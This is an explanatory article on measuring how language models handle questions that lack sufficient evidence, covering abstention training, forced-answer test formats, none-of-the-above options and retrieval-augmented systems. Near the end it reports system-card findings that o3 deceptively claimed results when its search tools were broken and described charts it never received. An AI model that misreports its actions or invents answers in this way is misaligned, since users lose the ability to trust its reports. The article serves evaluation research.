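Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether long reasoning contributes to the problem. They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, using a reward that penalises reasoning after a model has identified missing information:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × *accuracy* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*) / *n*

Here *accuracy* is 1 for a correct answer or justified abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. A model that identifies the gap in sentence 10 and abstains after 40 sentences in total scores 0.625. If it abstains after 12 sentences instead, it scores about 0.92.

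This reward shortened reasoning by 44% on average and improved abstention. The average gain in abstention is 14.7% in the abstract but 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the results section. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 0.03 on the same scale. But a reward for accuracy alone, which gave credit for justified abstention, also improved abstention and left reasoning length almost unchanged, so shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The successful rewards all gave credit for abstaining on unanswerable questions, which ordinary reasoning training seldom includes.

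Stopping a model's reasoning early can make it invent answers more often. Liu and colleagues used a program to stop Qwen3-8B's reasoning once its activations suggested that a problem was unanswerable. The share of invented answers rose from 16.6% to 30.3% when the model got no warning about missing information, but fell to 12.4% when it got one.

### When the error belongs to the model

An invented answer is still an error, even though training may explain why the model gave it instead of abstaining. If the prompt allowed abstention and the model had detected that information was missing, neither the question nor the test required it to invent an answer. An answer with an explicit assumption, such as a price for the boots written in terms of the unstated difference, is not an error of this kind.

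Liu and colleagues' test comes closest to isolating such cases, because its prompt forbade extra assumptions and specified how to abstain. In the table above, the five models abstained when interrupted but then invented an answer on about 4% to 13% of the problems. Some of these cases may not show real recognition, because a single "I don't know" counts. The models also broke the prompt's rules by inventing answers on a further 10% to 19% of the problems, but there they may not have noticed the gap.

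## What forced answering does to the error rate

When a test gives no credit for abstaining, a wrong answer to a question without sufficient evidence is hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to detect that the evidence was insufficient, or may have detected it and guessed anyway. How much this guessing distorts the error rate depends on how many questions lack sufficient evidence, how often the model guesses right, and whether it would have abstained if abstaining earned credit.

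### Five ways to force an answer

The most familiar form of forced answering is a multiple-choice question without a "none of these" option. If the list omits the right answer, every choice is wrong.

Instructions can have the same effect. One study asked ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for medical questions, to sort cases into four levels of urgency. The prompt told it to use only the information in the message and to choose an option even if it would normally ask a clarifying question. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object that this is more like an exam than a conversation with a patient, who could have answered a clarifying question.

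The output format may also prevent a model from abstaining. Decision models, a recent alternative to chatbots, return a probability for each choice on a list instead of writing text, and the probabilities must add up to 1. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) gave three of these models lists with no correct choice. Two of them, Jev and Liquid d1, answered every list. The top choice received an average probability of 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the model and the data. An application that uses only these numbers can't detect that the list was faulty.

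A fourth method is to resend the question until the model gives a usable answer. If a model abstains on 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting an answer within five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Any answer obtained this way would appear in the results even though the model usually abstains.

Finally, an evaluator can accept abstentions but score them as errors. This is the easiest form to correct afterwards, because the abstentions are still in the data and anyone can count them separately.

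Some tests fall between forced and free answering because their abstention option doesn't fit the situation. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) asked models about images obscured by fog or murky water. In fog with a visibility of 7.8 metres, Qwen-2B abstained on 85% of questions when the option read "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", but on only 53% when it read "I don't know". The wording made no difference for two other models. Another model, Smol-2.2B, chose the longer option on 96% of questions about clear images, so its choice revealed little about what it could see.

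### The error rate when every question gets an answer

Let *u* be the share of questions for which the evidence is insufficient, *e* the model's error rate on the remaining questions, and *g* the share of the insufficient-evidence questions that it guesses correctly. If the model answers everything, then

error rate = (1 − *u*) × *e* + *u* × (1 − *g*)

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, with *u* = 20%, *e* = 10% and *g* = 25%. The model makes 80 errors on the 800 questions with sufficient evidence and 150 on the other 200. The table compares this result with two variations.

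| Condition | Errors, sufficient evidence | Errors, insufficient evidence | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 80 | 150 | 230 |
| May abstain, and does so on 160 of the 200 | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Must answer, and the right option is absent on the 200 | 80 | 200 | 280 |

In the first condition, 65% of the errors occur where evidence is missing. The second condition assumes that the model still guesses on 40 of the questions with missing evidence, with the same 25% success rate, and never abstains on the other 800. In practice, it would probably abstain on some of those 800 too. If it abstained on 40 typical ones, it would avoid about 4 more errors but lose about 36 correct answers. In the third condition, guessing can't succeed, so *g* is zero.

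Forced answering also raises accuracy through lucky guesses. When the model must answer, it guesses correctly 50 times and its accuracy is 77%. When it may abstain, it guesses correctly only 10 times and its accuracy falls to 73%, although it makes less than half as many errors.

As models improve, questions that lack evidence account for a larger share of the errors under forced answering. A model that made no errors on questions with sufficient evidence would still have an error rate of 15%. If *e* fell from 10% to 2%, the total would fall only from 230 errors to 166, and 90% of the remaining errors would come from questions that lack evidence.

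### How the ranking can change

Suppose a second model has an error rate of 13% on questions with sufficient evidence but guesses right on 45% of the others. It makes 104 errors where the evidence is sufficient and 110 where it isn't, for a total of 214, which is fewer than the first model's 230. If both models may abstain and do so on the same 160 questions, the first model makes fewer errors, with 110 against the second's 126.

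In general, a model with a higher error rate on answerable questions still wins a forced test if

*u* × (its advantage in *g*) > (1 − *u*) × (its disadvantage in *e*)

Here the second model is 20 percentage points better on *g* and 3 points worse on *e*, so it leads whenever more than 13% of the questions lack sufficient evidence.

A model can be better at guessing because it is better at eliminating options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models depend on elimination by combining the options from several related questions into one list. A model that recognises the right answer can still find it, but one that relies on rejecting three poor alternatives now faces many plausible ones. Every model tested lost accuracy, some much more than others. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, InternVL3-8B fell from 39.6% to 22.1%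 and from fourth place to last among nine models, although several of the scores were close. The experiment doesn't measure *g* directly, because all the questions had answers, but it does show that models differ in a skill that would raise *g*.

### The same questions with and without an abstention option

The worked example assumes that the model would abstain on 160 of the 200 questions if it could. Checking this assumption requires giving real models the same kind of question with and without a way to abstain.

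Munot also gave the decision models lists in which the only suitable choice was an added "none of the above". When the other choices came from unrelated examples, the models selected the new option 93% to 100% of the time. When the other choices were passages chosen to resemble the right ones, they selected it 79% to 88% of the time. In a third dataset, models had to select the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state had violated. The cases involved no violation, but the models chose "none of the above" for only 7% to 37% of them. Adding a suitable option therefore removed most of the wrong choices in the first two settings, but most remained in the legal cases.

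Eltahir and colleagues compared listing abstention as an answer option with only allowing it in the instructions. They grouped questions about long passages in fives and removed the right answers to two questions in each group. In one format, the instructions allowed the reply "none" and all the options were in one combined list. In the other, each question had its own options, including "none of these". The table shows results for five of the 11 models.

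| Model | Answered when answer was absent: permission only | Same, with printed option | Abstained when answer was present: permission only | Same, with printed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 10.3% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 12.0% | 14.4% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2% | 55.3% | 2.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 52.2% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% | 38.0% | 3.2% | 26.8% |

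The printed option reduced false answers for all 11 models and increased needless abstentions for 10. In a test of 1,000 such questions, 400 of them unanswerable, Gemini 3.6 Flash would give 63 fewer false answers and abstain needlessly 76 more times. The format also affected the ranking. Gemma 3 27B gave slightly fewer false answers than Qwen2.5-7B with permission only, but many more with the printed option. Part of these differences may come from the combined list, which is a harder task, rather than from the printed option.

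Adding a "None of the above" option can also make abstention less likely. Miyai and colleagues tested LLaVA-NeXT-34B on image questions whose correct option was missing. When the prompt did not mention abstaining, the model's dual accuracy was 53.2%, with credit given for objections in its own words. Dual accuracy fell to 29.9% when the prompt added "None of the above", but that prompt also told the model to answer with only an option's letter, which ruled out such objections and left no room for reasoning.

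Models can be less likely to choose the correct answer when it is "None of the above". *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Replacing the right answer with "None of the above" lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 90.8% to 65.7%, while replacing one of the wrong answers had little effect on any model. In an earlier study cited by the paper, students' average score similarly fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was correct.

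Training reduces this reluctance but lowers accuracy on other questions. Before training on such questions, Llama 3 8B chose "None of the above" in 28.5% of cases where it was the right answer. The better of two training methods raised this to 57.7%, but accuracy on questions where "None of the above" was a wrong option fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. The model had partly learned to choose the option more often, whether or not it was right.

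### When the right option is missing but abstention is allowed

Abstain-QA, an early test of this kind, has 2,900 multiple-choice questions about general facts, academic subjects and Carnatic music, a southern Indian tradition. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, replaced the right option with a wrong one in half of the questions. Every question also has the option "I Don't Know/None of the above".

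On the general-fact questions with no correct option, GPT-4 Turbo abstained 83.6% of the time. A warning about the consequences of wrong answers raised this to 97.8%, while accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 91.2% to 87.0%. On the academic questions, the same warning raised abstention only from 26.0% to 38.6%. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but the comparison shows that the same model can handle missing options well on simple facts and badly on harder material.

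Combining "I don't know" and "none of the above" in one option makes the result hard to interpret, because the first describes the model's knowledge and the second is a claim about the listed answers. A model that knows nothing about Carnatic music can earn credit by choosing the same option as an expert who has ruled out every listed answer.

ArcticAbstain, published in October 2026, has two versions of each question, both with an option to abstain, to measure a model's general tendency to abstain. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, started with 194 questions based on findings in Arctic research papers. One version of each question has the right answer, three wrong answers and "I abstain from answering". The other replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one. Eight models answered each version three times without seeing the papers.

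| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer absent | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |
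| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 |

Removing the right answer increased abstention by an average of only 5.05 percentage points. After Wilcox and colleagues adjusted for testing eight models, only the changes for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra were statistically significant. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 74% of the lists without the right answer, but it also abstained on most of the lists with it (first column), so the 74% overstates how often it recognised that the answer was missing.

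Some of the abstentions on lists that contained a valid answer were probably justified. Wilcox and colleagues call them all false, but the models had no documents and may not have known the answer. Other figures from Wilcox and colleagues imply that, with the right answer present, ChatGPT Astra was right about 34% of the time, wrong about 3% and abstained otherwise, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol was right about 58% of the time and wrong about 42%. When the right answer was absent, ChatGPT Astra's share of wrong choices rose from about 3% to 26%. The test format allowed it to abstain, so it could have avoided all of these errors.

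No expert reviewed the questions or their wrong answers, and Wilcox and colleagues did not measure how many contain mistakes. If an option marked wrong is defensible, choosing it isn't an error. The research papers still answer the questions after the right option is removed, so ArcticAbstain tests only whether a model rejects a faulty list, not whether it recognises that nobody has enough evidence.

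To rule out ignorance as the cause of wrong choices, Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, gave models 1,118 mathematics questions three times and kept only those that a model answered correctly every time. They then removed the right option and told the model to choose "ABSTAIN" if no option was valid. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option in 10.2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4% and GPT-4.1-nano in 45.5%. Since these models had repeatedly chosen the right answer and could abstain, neither ignorance nor forced answering explains these errors well.

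Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option in 31.2% of cases when the prompt gave only the points for each outcome, and in 9.1% when the prompt mentioned that all the options might be invalid. Changing the penalty for an error from half a point to two points had almost no effect. This is consistent with rational behavior, since a model should abstain at any penalty if it knows every option is wrong and has no reason to abstain if it hasn't noticed.

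### The misattribution argument

The claim that forced answering makes missing evidence look like a fault of the model has five premises:

1. For some questions, the available evidence doesn't determine the right answer, or the options don't include it.
2. The test gives no creditable way to abstain, so the model answers those questions.
3. Some of these answers are wrong, and the evaluator counts them as errors.
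4. The model would have abstained on at least some of those questions if the test had allowed it.
5. Readers treat the error rate as a measure of faults in the model.

If all five are true, the error rate overstates the model's faults by the number of errors that would disappear if the model could abstain. In the worked example, this is 120 of the 150 errors on questions with insufficient evidence.

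The first three premises are easy to check from the questions, the test's rules and the replies. The fourth is the weakest because it concerns what the model would have done under different rules. In Munot's experiment, it holds for most of the lists with unrelated choices but for few of the legal cases. In ArcticAbstain, most models barely changed their behavior when the right answer was missing, even though they could abstain. An evaluator therefore can't discount every error on questions with missing evidence as a product of the format, and has to run the same questions with an abstention option to see which errors go away. Even this test can miss cases in which a model detects a gap but answers anyway because it infers that the user wants an answer.

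Some tests let a model object to a question in its own words. Kirichenko and colleagues told their grader to count pointing out a problem with the question as an abstention, and LLaVA-NeXT-34B had considerable success with free-text objections in the tests by Miyai and colleagues. Other tests give no credit for an objection, because a program accepts only a letter or the grader marks any reply without an answer as wrong. A prompt that orders the model to choose is an intermediate case. The model can still object, but only by breaking an instruction, so the absence of an objection is weak evidence that it saw no problem.

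Another objection is that the model may know the answer from training, even if the supplied document doesn't contain it. The first premise is then false for that question, because the model had sufficient evidence from another source. When Eltahir and colleagues removed the long passages that their questions were about, models kept 44% of their accuracy on average. Some of that must be luck, since each question had four options, but some probably came from training or from clues in the options. If a model guesses right far more often than chance, as the second model in the worked example does, the evaluator should check whether the evidence was insufficient.

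Forced answering can be unfair even when every model takes the same test. In the worked example, both models face the same share of questions with insufficient evidence, but one is better at guessing, and it scores higher despite making more errors on the questions that have answers. Forced answering also hides differences in caution, because it treats a model that would have abstained on all 200 questions the same as one that would never abstain.

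The disputed medical study reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first compared answer formats on an asthma case that language models had drafted under a physician's direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 attempts when it had to give one letter from A to D, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 went from 4 correct answers to 25. The format therefore caused the errors by Gemini and GPT-5.2, while two Claude models answered correctly every time in both formats.

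The result reversed when Fraile Navarro and colleagues used 60 cases from the original study and six models.

| Format | Within the accepted range | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, forced letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, forced letter | 84.4% | 21% |

(The last column covers only four cases, which each of the six models answered twice.)

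Forced answering produced fewer errors here, partly because of the grading. Every free-text reply rated too low in urgency for the four emergencies had advised same-day care. Graders had to fit this advice into a scale with levels for "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", and they chose the first. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report, which a single-message test can't follow up. Free text therefore removes one source of error, but having a grader convert it back into categories can add another.

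### The case for forced answering

Forced answering lets an evaluator compare what models know regardless of how cautious they are, as in the comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini described earlier. In ArcticAbstain, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on 48.5% of the questions with a right answer, so an evaluator can't tell from the results how many of those it could have answered.

Forced answering also reveals partial knowledge. Suppose a model can rule out two of four options on 100 questions but can't choose between the remaining two. If it has to answer, it will get about 50 right, twice as many as blind guessing would. If it may abstain, it might abstain on all 100 and get the same score as a model that abstains because it can't rule out any options.

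Some real decisions are also forced. A nurse on a telephone line has to tell a caller whether to go to hospital, even if the caller's description is vague. A test that requires a choice is useful for such cases, provided that its answer key contains the best decision given the available information, rather than a fact that the information can't establish.

These purposes all require enough evidence to answer the question, or at least an answer key that accounts for missing evidence. They don't justify forcing an answer to a question such as "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?", because she didn't discover it and there is no date to know.

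### What each reply shows about the model

To interpret a reply, an evaluator needs to know whether the model had sufficient evidence as well as whether the reply was right.

| Reply | Evidence sufficient | Evidence insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Probably knowledge or sound reasoning, possibly a lucky guess | Luck, a clue in the question, or evidence that the evaluator overlooked |
| Wrong | A fault of the model, such as missing knowledge, misreading or poor reasoning | If forced, little about the model. If it could abstain, a failure to notice the gap or act on it |
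| Abstained | Over-abstention, from either missing knowledge or excessive caution | Appropriate, though the model may have abstained for the wrong reason |

In the second column, "right" means that the reply matches the answer key, since the evidence doesn't support any answer. In the first column, "sufficient" must refer to the evidence available to the model being tested. In a closed-book test, it is often uncertain whether the model has sufficient evidence, so a wrong reply may not fit clearly into either column.

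The opposite mistake is to treat a model's ignorance as missing evidence. An evaluator might see that a model failed a question, wrongly decide that the question was unanswerable, and remove it. In the worked example, the model makes 80 errors on the 800 questions with sufficient evidence. If the evaluator wrongly removed 50 of the failed questions, 30 errors would remain on 750 questions, and the measured error rate would fall from 10% to 4%.

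Relying on a model's replies can lead to this mistake. A reply that the passage doesn't contain the answer may be correct, or the model may have overlooked a sentence. Abstain-QA's combined option doesn't separate these cases, because a model selects it both when it fails to recognise the right answer and when it correctly finds no valid one. Evaluators should therefore decide whether the evidence is sufficient before they look at the replies, for example by checking whether the supplied documents support an answer. Kim and Jung's approach can then help explain a wrong choice, because a model that has repeatedly solved a question has shown that it can find the answer.

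## When the documents given to the model lack the answer

Many systems search a collection of documents and give the model what they find before it answers a question. This design, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets an evaluator read exactly what the model received. It also adds several points at which evidence can be lost before reaching the model.

### Where the evidence can be lost

A basic retrieval system works in four steps:

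1. The developers assemble a collection of documents, and a program splits it into passages.
2. When a question arrives, a search program ranks the passages by how well they match it.
3. The system puts the highest-ranked passages into the prompt, up to a length limit.
4. The model reads the prompt and replies.

The table follows the earlier question about when the second season of *This Is Us* came out on DVD. The season's Wikipedia page did not give the answer, September 11, 2018.

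| Where the evidence is lost | Example | What went wrong if the model gives a false date |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the collection | The collection contains only the Wikipedia page | The model failed to abstain |
| Present but not retrieved | The search returns a cast list instead of a shop's page with the date | The model failed to abstain |
| Retrieved but cut off | The date comes after the length limit | The model failed to abstain |
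| Supplied and misread | The prompt contains the date, but the model gives the first broadcast date | The model made a reading error |

If the date isn't in the prompt, the model can't find it by reading more carefully. The developers may need a larger collection or a better search program, but the model's own error was answering without evidence. A single accuracy figure for the whole system combines all four cases, though some tests partly separate them. Cheng and colleagues score closed-book recall, search and the use of supplied documents separately, and Do and colleagues isolated the IRB questions for which the search had found the right documents.

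### Deciding whether the passages are sufficient

Passages can be closely related to a question without answering it, so relevance is a poor guide to whether the model had enough evidence. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, instead call a set of passages sufficient for a question if and only if there is an answer that is plausible given the information in the passages. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace.

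The definition doesn't depend on the answer key, so a person or program can apply it without knowing the correct answer. A passage with a false date can therefore count as sufficient, even though a model that reads it correctly will give an answer that doesn't match the key.

The passages must also settle any ambiguity. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a passage that says only that he lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, since no train runs from Texas to France.

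Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label large datasets. They gave it the question, the passages and one worked example, and told it to list the smaller questions it would need to settle, answer them, and then decide whether the passages were sufficient. Its decisions matched human labels on 93.0% of 115 difficult items, compared with 87.0% without the worked example. A simple program that searched the passages for the answer key's answer reached 80.9%.

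The labeller made eight errors on 115 items, four in each direction. The sample is small, so the result is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

### Results with sufficient and insufficient passages

The table shows how four models from 2024 performed on the 115 items with human labels, of which 63 had sufficient passages and 52 did not.

| Model | Right, sufficient | Abstained, sufficient | Wrong, sufficient | Right, insufficient | Abstained, insufficient | Wrong, insufficient |
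|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Claude gave 21 wrong answers, 19 of them on items with insufficient passages, so its main problem was failing to abstain. Gemma gave 34 wrong answers, 16 of them on items with sufficient passages, so better retrieval would not have fixed many of its errors. All four models abstained on at least half of the items with insufficient passages, so the test format did not prevent abstention.

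When the passages contain enough information to answer the question, some errors may have causes other than misreading. Joren and colleagues found cases in their larger datasets where the source contradicted the answer key. In other cases, the model had the necessary facts but failed to combine them or do the arithmetic. They often couldn't determine the cause of an error.

The larger datasets also contained many questions whose passages lacked enough information to answer them. The next table uses the automatic labels and shows how often two of the models were right.

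| Dataset | Questions with sufficient passages | Gemini 1.5 Pro, sufficient | Gemini 1.5 Pro, insufficient | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sufficient | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 77.4% | 89.1% | 41.2% | 73.1% | 33.3% |
| MuSiQue | 44.6% | 83.4% | 49.5% | 74.0% | 40.4% |
| HotpotQA | About 44% | 67.5% | 49.4% | 66.7% | 38.3% |

FreshQA tests facts that change over time and comes with web pages that its makers chose to support the answers, but the labeller judged those pages insufficient for more than a fifth of the questions. For MuSiQue, Joren and colleagues used only the questions that its makers considered answerable, but the passages were insufficient for over half of them.

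The missing evidence was usually absent from the retrieved text rather than cut off by the length limit. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens gave somewhat more items sufficient context, and raising it again to 10,000 had almost no effect.

Supplying documents can also make a model less likely to abstain. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents, but 66.1% wrongly when the documents were insufficient to answer the question. They suggest that the extra text increases the model's confidence. The 10.2% covers all the questions, so the comparison overstates the effect if the questions with insufficient documents were harder than the rest. A fall in abstention alone would be weaker evidence than the rise in wrong answers, since a model should abstain less when the documents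 contain the answer.

### Right answers from insufficient passages

It is surprising that Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on almost half of the MuSiQue questions with insufficient passages. Joren and colleagues identify several possible reasons:

- The model already knew the answer from training.
- The question had few possible answers. A guess about whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year has an even chance of being right.
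- The passages supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. One question asks about the role that the star of *Claudine's Return* played in *Married... with Children*. The passages list the film's actresses but not their television roles.
- The question was ambiguous, and the model chose the reading in the answer key.
- The answer required more steps than the labeller managed to follow.
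- The labeller or the grader made a mistake.

Joren and colleagues believe that knowledge from training explains most of these answers. It can't explain all of them, because some remained after they removed questions that the model could answer without documents. Labelling errors probably explain only a small part. Of the 115 human-labelled items, the labeller called 53 insufficient, but about 4 of those were sufficient. If the same share applied to MuSiQue, and Gemini answered the mislabelled items correctly as often as other sufficient ones, these errors would account for about 6 of the 49.5 percentage points.

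Results on the human-labelled items suggest that prior knowledge is important. Joren and colleagues chose items that depend on the passages, and when the passages were insufficient, three of the four models in the table were right only 9.6% of the time.

The model's memory can supply what the documents lack, as with the SQuAD 2.0 question about plague. In the *Claudine's Return* example, that memory and the documents could together be enough to answer the question. An answer that draws on memory deserves credit unless the system is supposed to rely only on its documents, as when it tells employees what their company's policy says.

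Withholding every answer when the passages are insufficient would also discard these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small statistical model to predict errors from both the sufficiency label and the language model's stated confidence. For most datasets and models, this made the remaining answers more accurate than using confidence alone, with gains of more than 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA at the most cautious settings. It gave no benefit for Gemma on MuSiQue.

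Training a model to abstain proved harder. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions. For 400 questions with insufficient passages, they replaced the original answer with "I don't know". The model's abstention rate on test questions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its error rate rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. When all 2,000 examples kept their original answers, the trained model never abstained. The 400 changed examples were evidently too few to offset the other 1,600, which trained the model to answer.

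### Diagnosing one wrong answer

An evaluator can investigate an individual error by asking the question again with different passages. Suppose a system receives the season's Wikipedia page and gives the first broadcast date of *This Is Us* as the DVD release date. The evaluator can repeat the question with the correct passage, with no passages, and with irrelevant passages about other television series.

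| Passages supplied | Reply | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A page with the DVD date | September 11, 2018 | The model can answer when it has the evidence |
| A page with the DVD date | Another date | The model misread the page |
| None | September 11, 2018 | The model knows the date, so the Wikipedia page misled it |
| None | "I don't know" | The model doesn't recall the date and recognises this |
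| None | Another date | The model invents dates even without documents |
| Irrelevant | "I don't know" | The model ignores text that is clearly about something else |
| Irrelevant | A date from one of the passages | The model accepts almost any date in the text as an answer |

Suppose the model gives the right date with the correct page and answers "I don't know" in the other two tests. It can find the date on the page but can't supply it from memory, so the original system failed to supply the evidence. The model's error was to give a related date from the Wikipedia page instead of abstaining. Training it to read more carefully for dates would not have produced the right answer, but a better search might have. The evaluator can search the collection for the DVD date to find out whether the page was missing or the search program missed it.

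If the model gives the right date both with the correct page and without any passages, the evaluator can't tell whether it read the page or relied on memory. Changing the date on the page would help, because a model that reads the page would then give the altered date instead of September 11, 2018.

The evaluator should run each test several times, since replies can vary. The model should be allowed to abstain every time, because the evaluator can learn little about it from an answer it was forced to give without evidence.

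### Six kinds of request a retrieval system should not simply answer

Evaluators can also generate unanswerable requests for a particular document collection. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) introduced UAEval4RAG, a tool that generates six kinds of these requests. The table shows how often two models replied acceptably when the collection was a set of Wikipedia articles for TriviaQA.

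| Kind of request | Example | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | "Is a pet allowed?" | 17% | 30% |
| False presupposition | When the first Disney resort in Georgia opened | 81% | 94% |
| Nonsensical | "How do I turn purple into time?" | 46% | 79% |
| Unsupported format | Asking a text-only system for a photo | 32% | 88% |
| Unsafe | A harmful request related to the collection | 58% | 76% |
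| Outside the collection | A question based on recent news | 81% | 95% |

The acceptable response depends on the kind of request. For an underspecified question, the system may refuse, ask for clarification or cover several possibilities. For an unsupported format, it must say that it can't handle that format. GPT-4o's average of 52.5% combines these skills, so it is a poor measure of how the model handles missing evidence. Requests for information outside the collection test that most directly, and both models did well on them.

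To create such a request, the program extracts key phrases from the collection, finds recent news articles on the same subjects and writes a question based on one of them. It then searches the collection and checks that none of the retrieved passages contain the answer. The search may miss a passage that does contain it. The request would then test a retrieval failure, although a model without the passage should still abstain. A model with more recent training data might also be able to answer from that data.

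*Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025) presents 3,048 questions that require several steps of reasoning, to meet the need for harder questions. It compares four retrieval systems on these questions and on an equal number of UAEval4RAG's requests from outside the collection.

A model's instructions strongly affect how often it abstains instead of answering. Peng and colleagues tried three prompts on MuSiQue questions and on unanswerable requests for the same collection.

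| Prompt | Correct on answerable questions | Acceptable on unanswerable requests |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 49.0% | 61.7% |
| Second prompt | 44.0% | 85.8% |
| Third prompt | 16.0% | 88.0% |

On MuSiQue, the third prompt scored 2.2 percentage points higher than the second on unanswerable requests but 28 points lower on answerable questions. An evaluator who measured only unanswerable requests would choose the third prompt, even though it made the system far less useful. On the easier TriviaQA questions, the second prompt raised the share of acceptable replies from 53.2% to 84.3% without reducing correctness. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the three language models that Peng and colleagues checked agreed with people on only 81% to 84% of decisions about whether a reply was acceptable.

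### Search agents and when to stop

A search agent can respond to insufficient passages by searching again, so it also has to determine when to stop searching. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that does this by checking whether the evidence is sufficient. One component checks the question, the retrieved passages and a draft answer, and lists what is missing. Another uses that list to write new searches. This repeats until the evidence is complete or the checking component finds that a source isn't relevant.

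In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so the system searches for "rashes" and finds the information. If it had still found nothing, the system should have replied that the records mention no allergic reaction, because saying that the patient had none would be unsupported and possibly dangerous.

Rashtchian and Juan tested the system on 824 questions from FRAMES, with a collection of 2,676 documents. When the system also had to choose between these documents and three unrelated collections, it answered 90.1% of the questions correctly. This shows that persistence helps when the answer can be found. They report no results for unanswerable questions, so we can't tell whether the system stops at the right time or eventually accepts weak evidence.

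A good stopping rule depends on how likely the collection is to contain the answer and how likely each search is to find it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the collection contains the answer, and each search has a 60% chance of finding it if it is there. The chance that the answer is there falls to 29% after one failed search, 14% after two, and 6% after three. At some point, the chance of finding the answer is too small to justify another search. But this calculation assumes that the searches are independent. Three searches with nearly the same wording might all miss the same page, so their failure would give the agent less reason to conclude that the answer is absent than three independent failures would.

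A search can also fail because the search tool doesn't work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test with broken browsing tools, in which OpenAI classified 61% of o3's replies as deceptive, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. A model that can't search should report the failure, because "I found no answer" would wrongly imply that it had searched.

### Describing an image that isn't there

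OpenAI ran a similar test with CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, after removing every image. It classified 87% of o3's replies as deceptive, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. Because the models never received the charts, a reply that describes one can't be the result of misreading it.

OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This is narrower than giving a false answer, and a model could describe a missing chart without noticing that it was missing. The classification alone doesn't show whether the model noticed.

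The improvement may also be partly specific to this kind of test. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on requests with important content removed, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. On AbstentionBench, which covers many other reasons for abstaining, the model abstained on only 53% of unanswerable questions, compared with 44% for o3.

Newer models don't necessarily handle missing information better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 in tests based on health conversations. This made its replies more precise when it had enough information, but it was worse at asking for details that might be missing.

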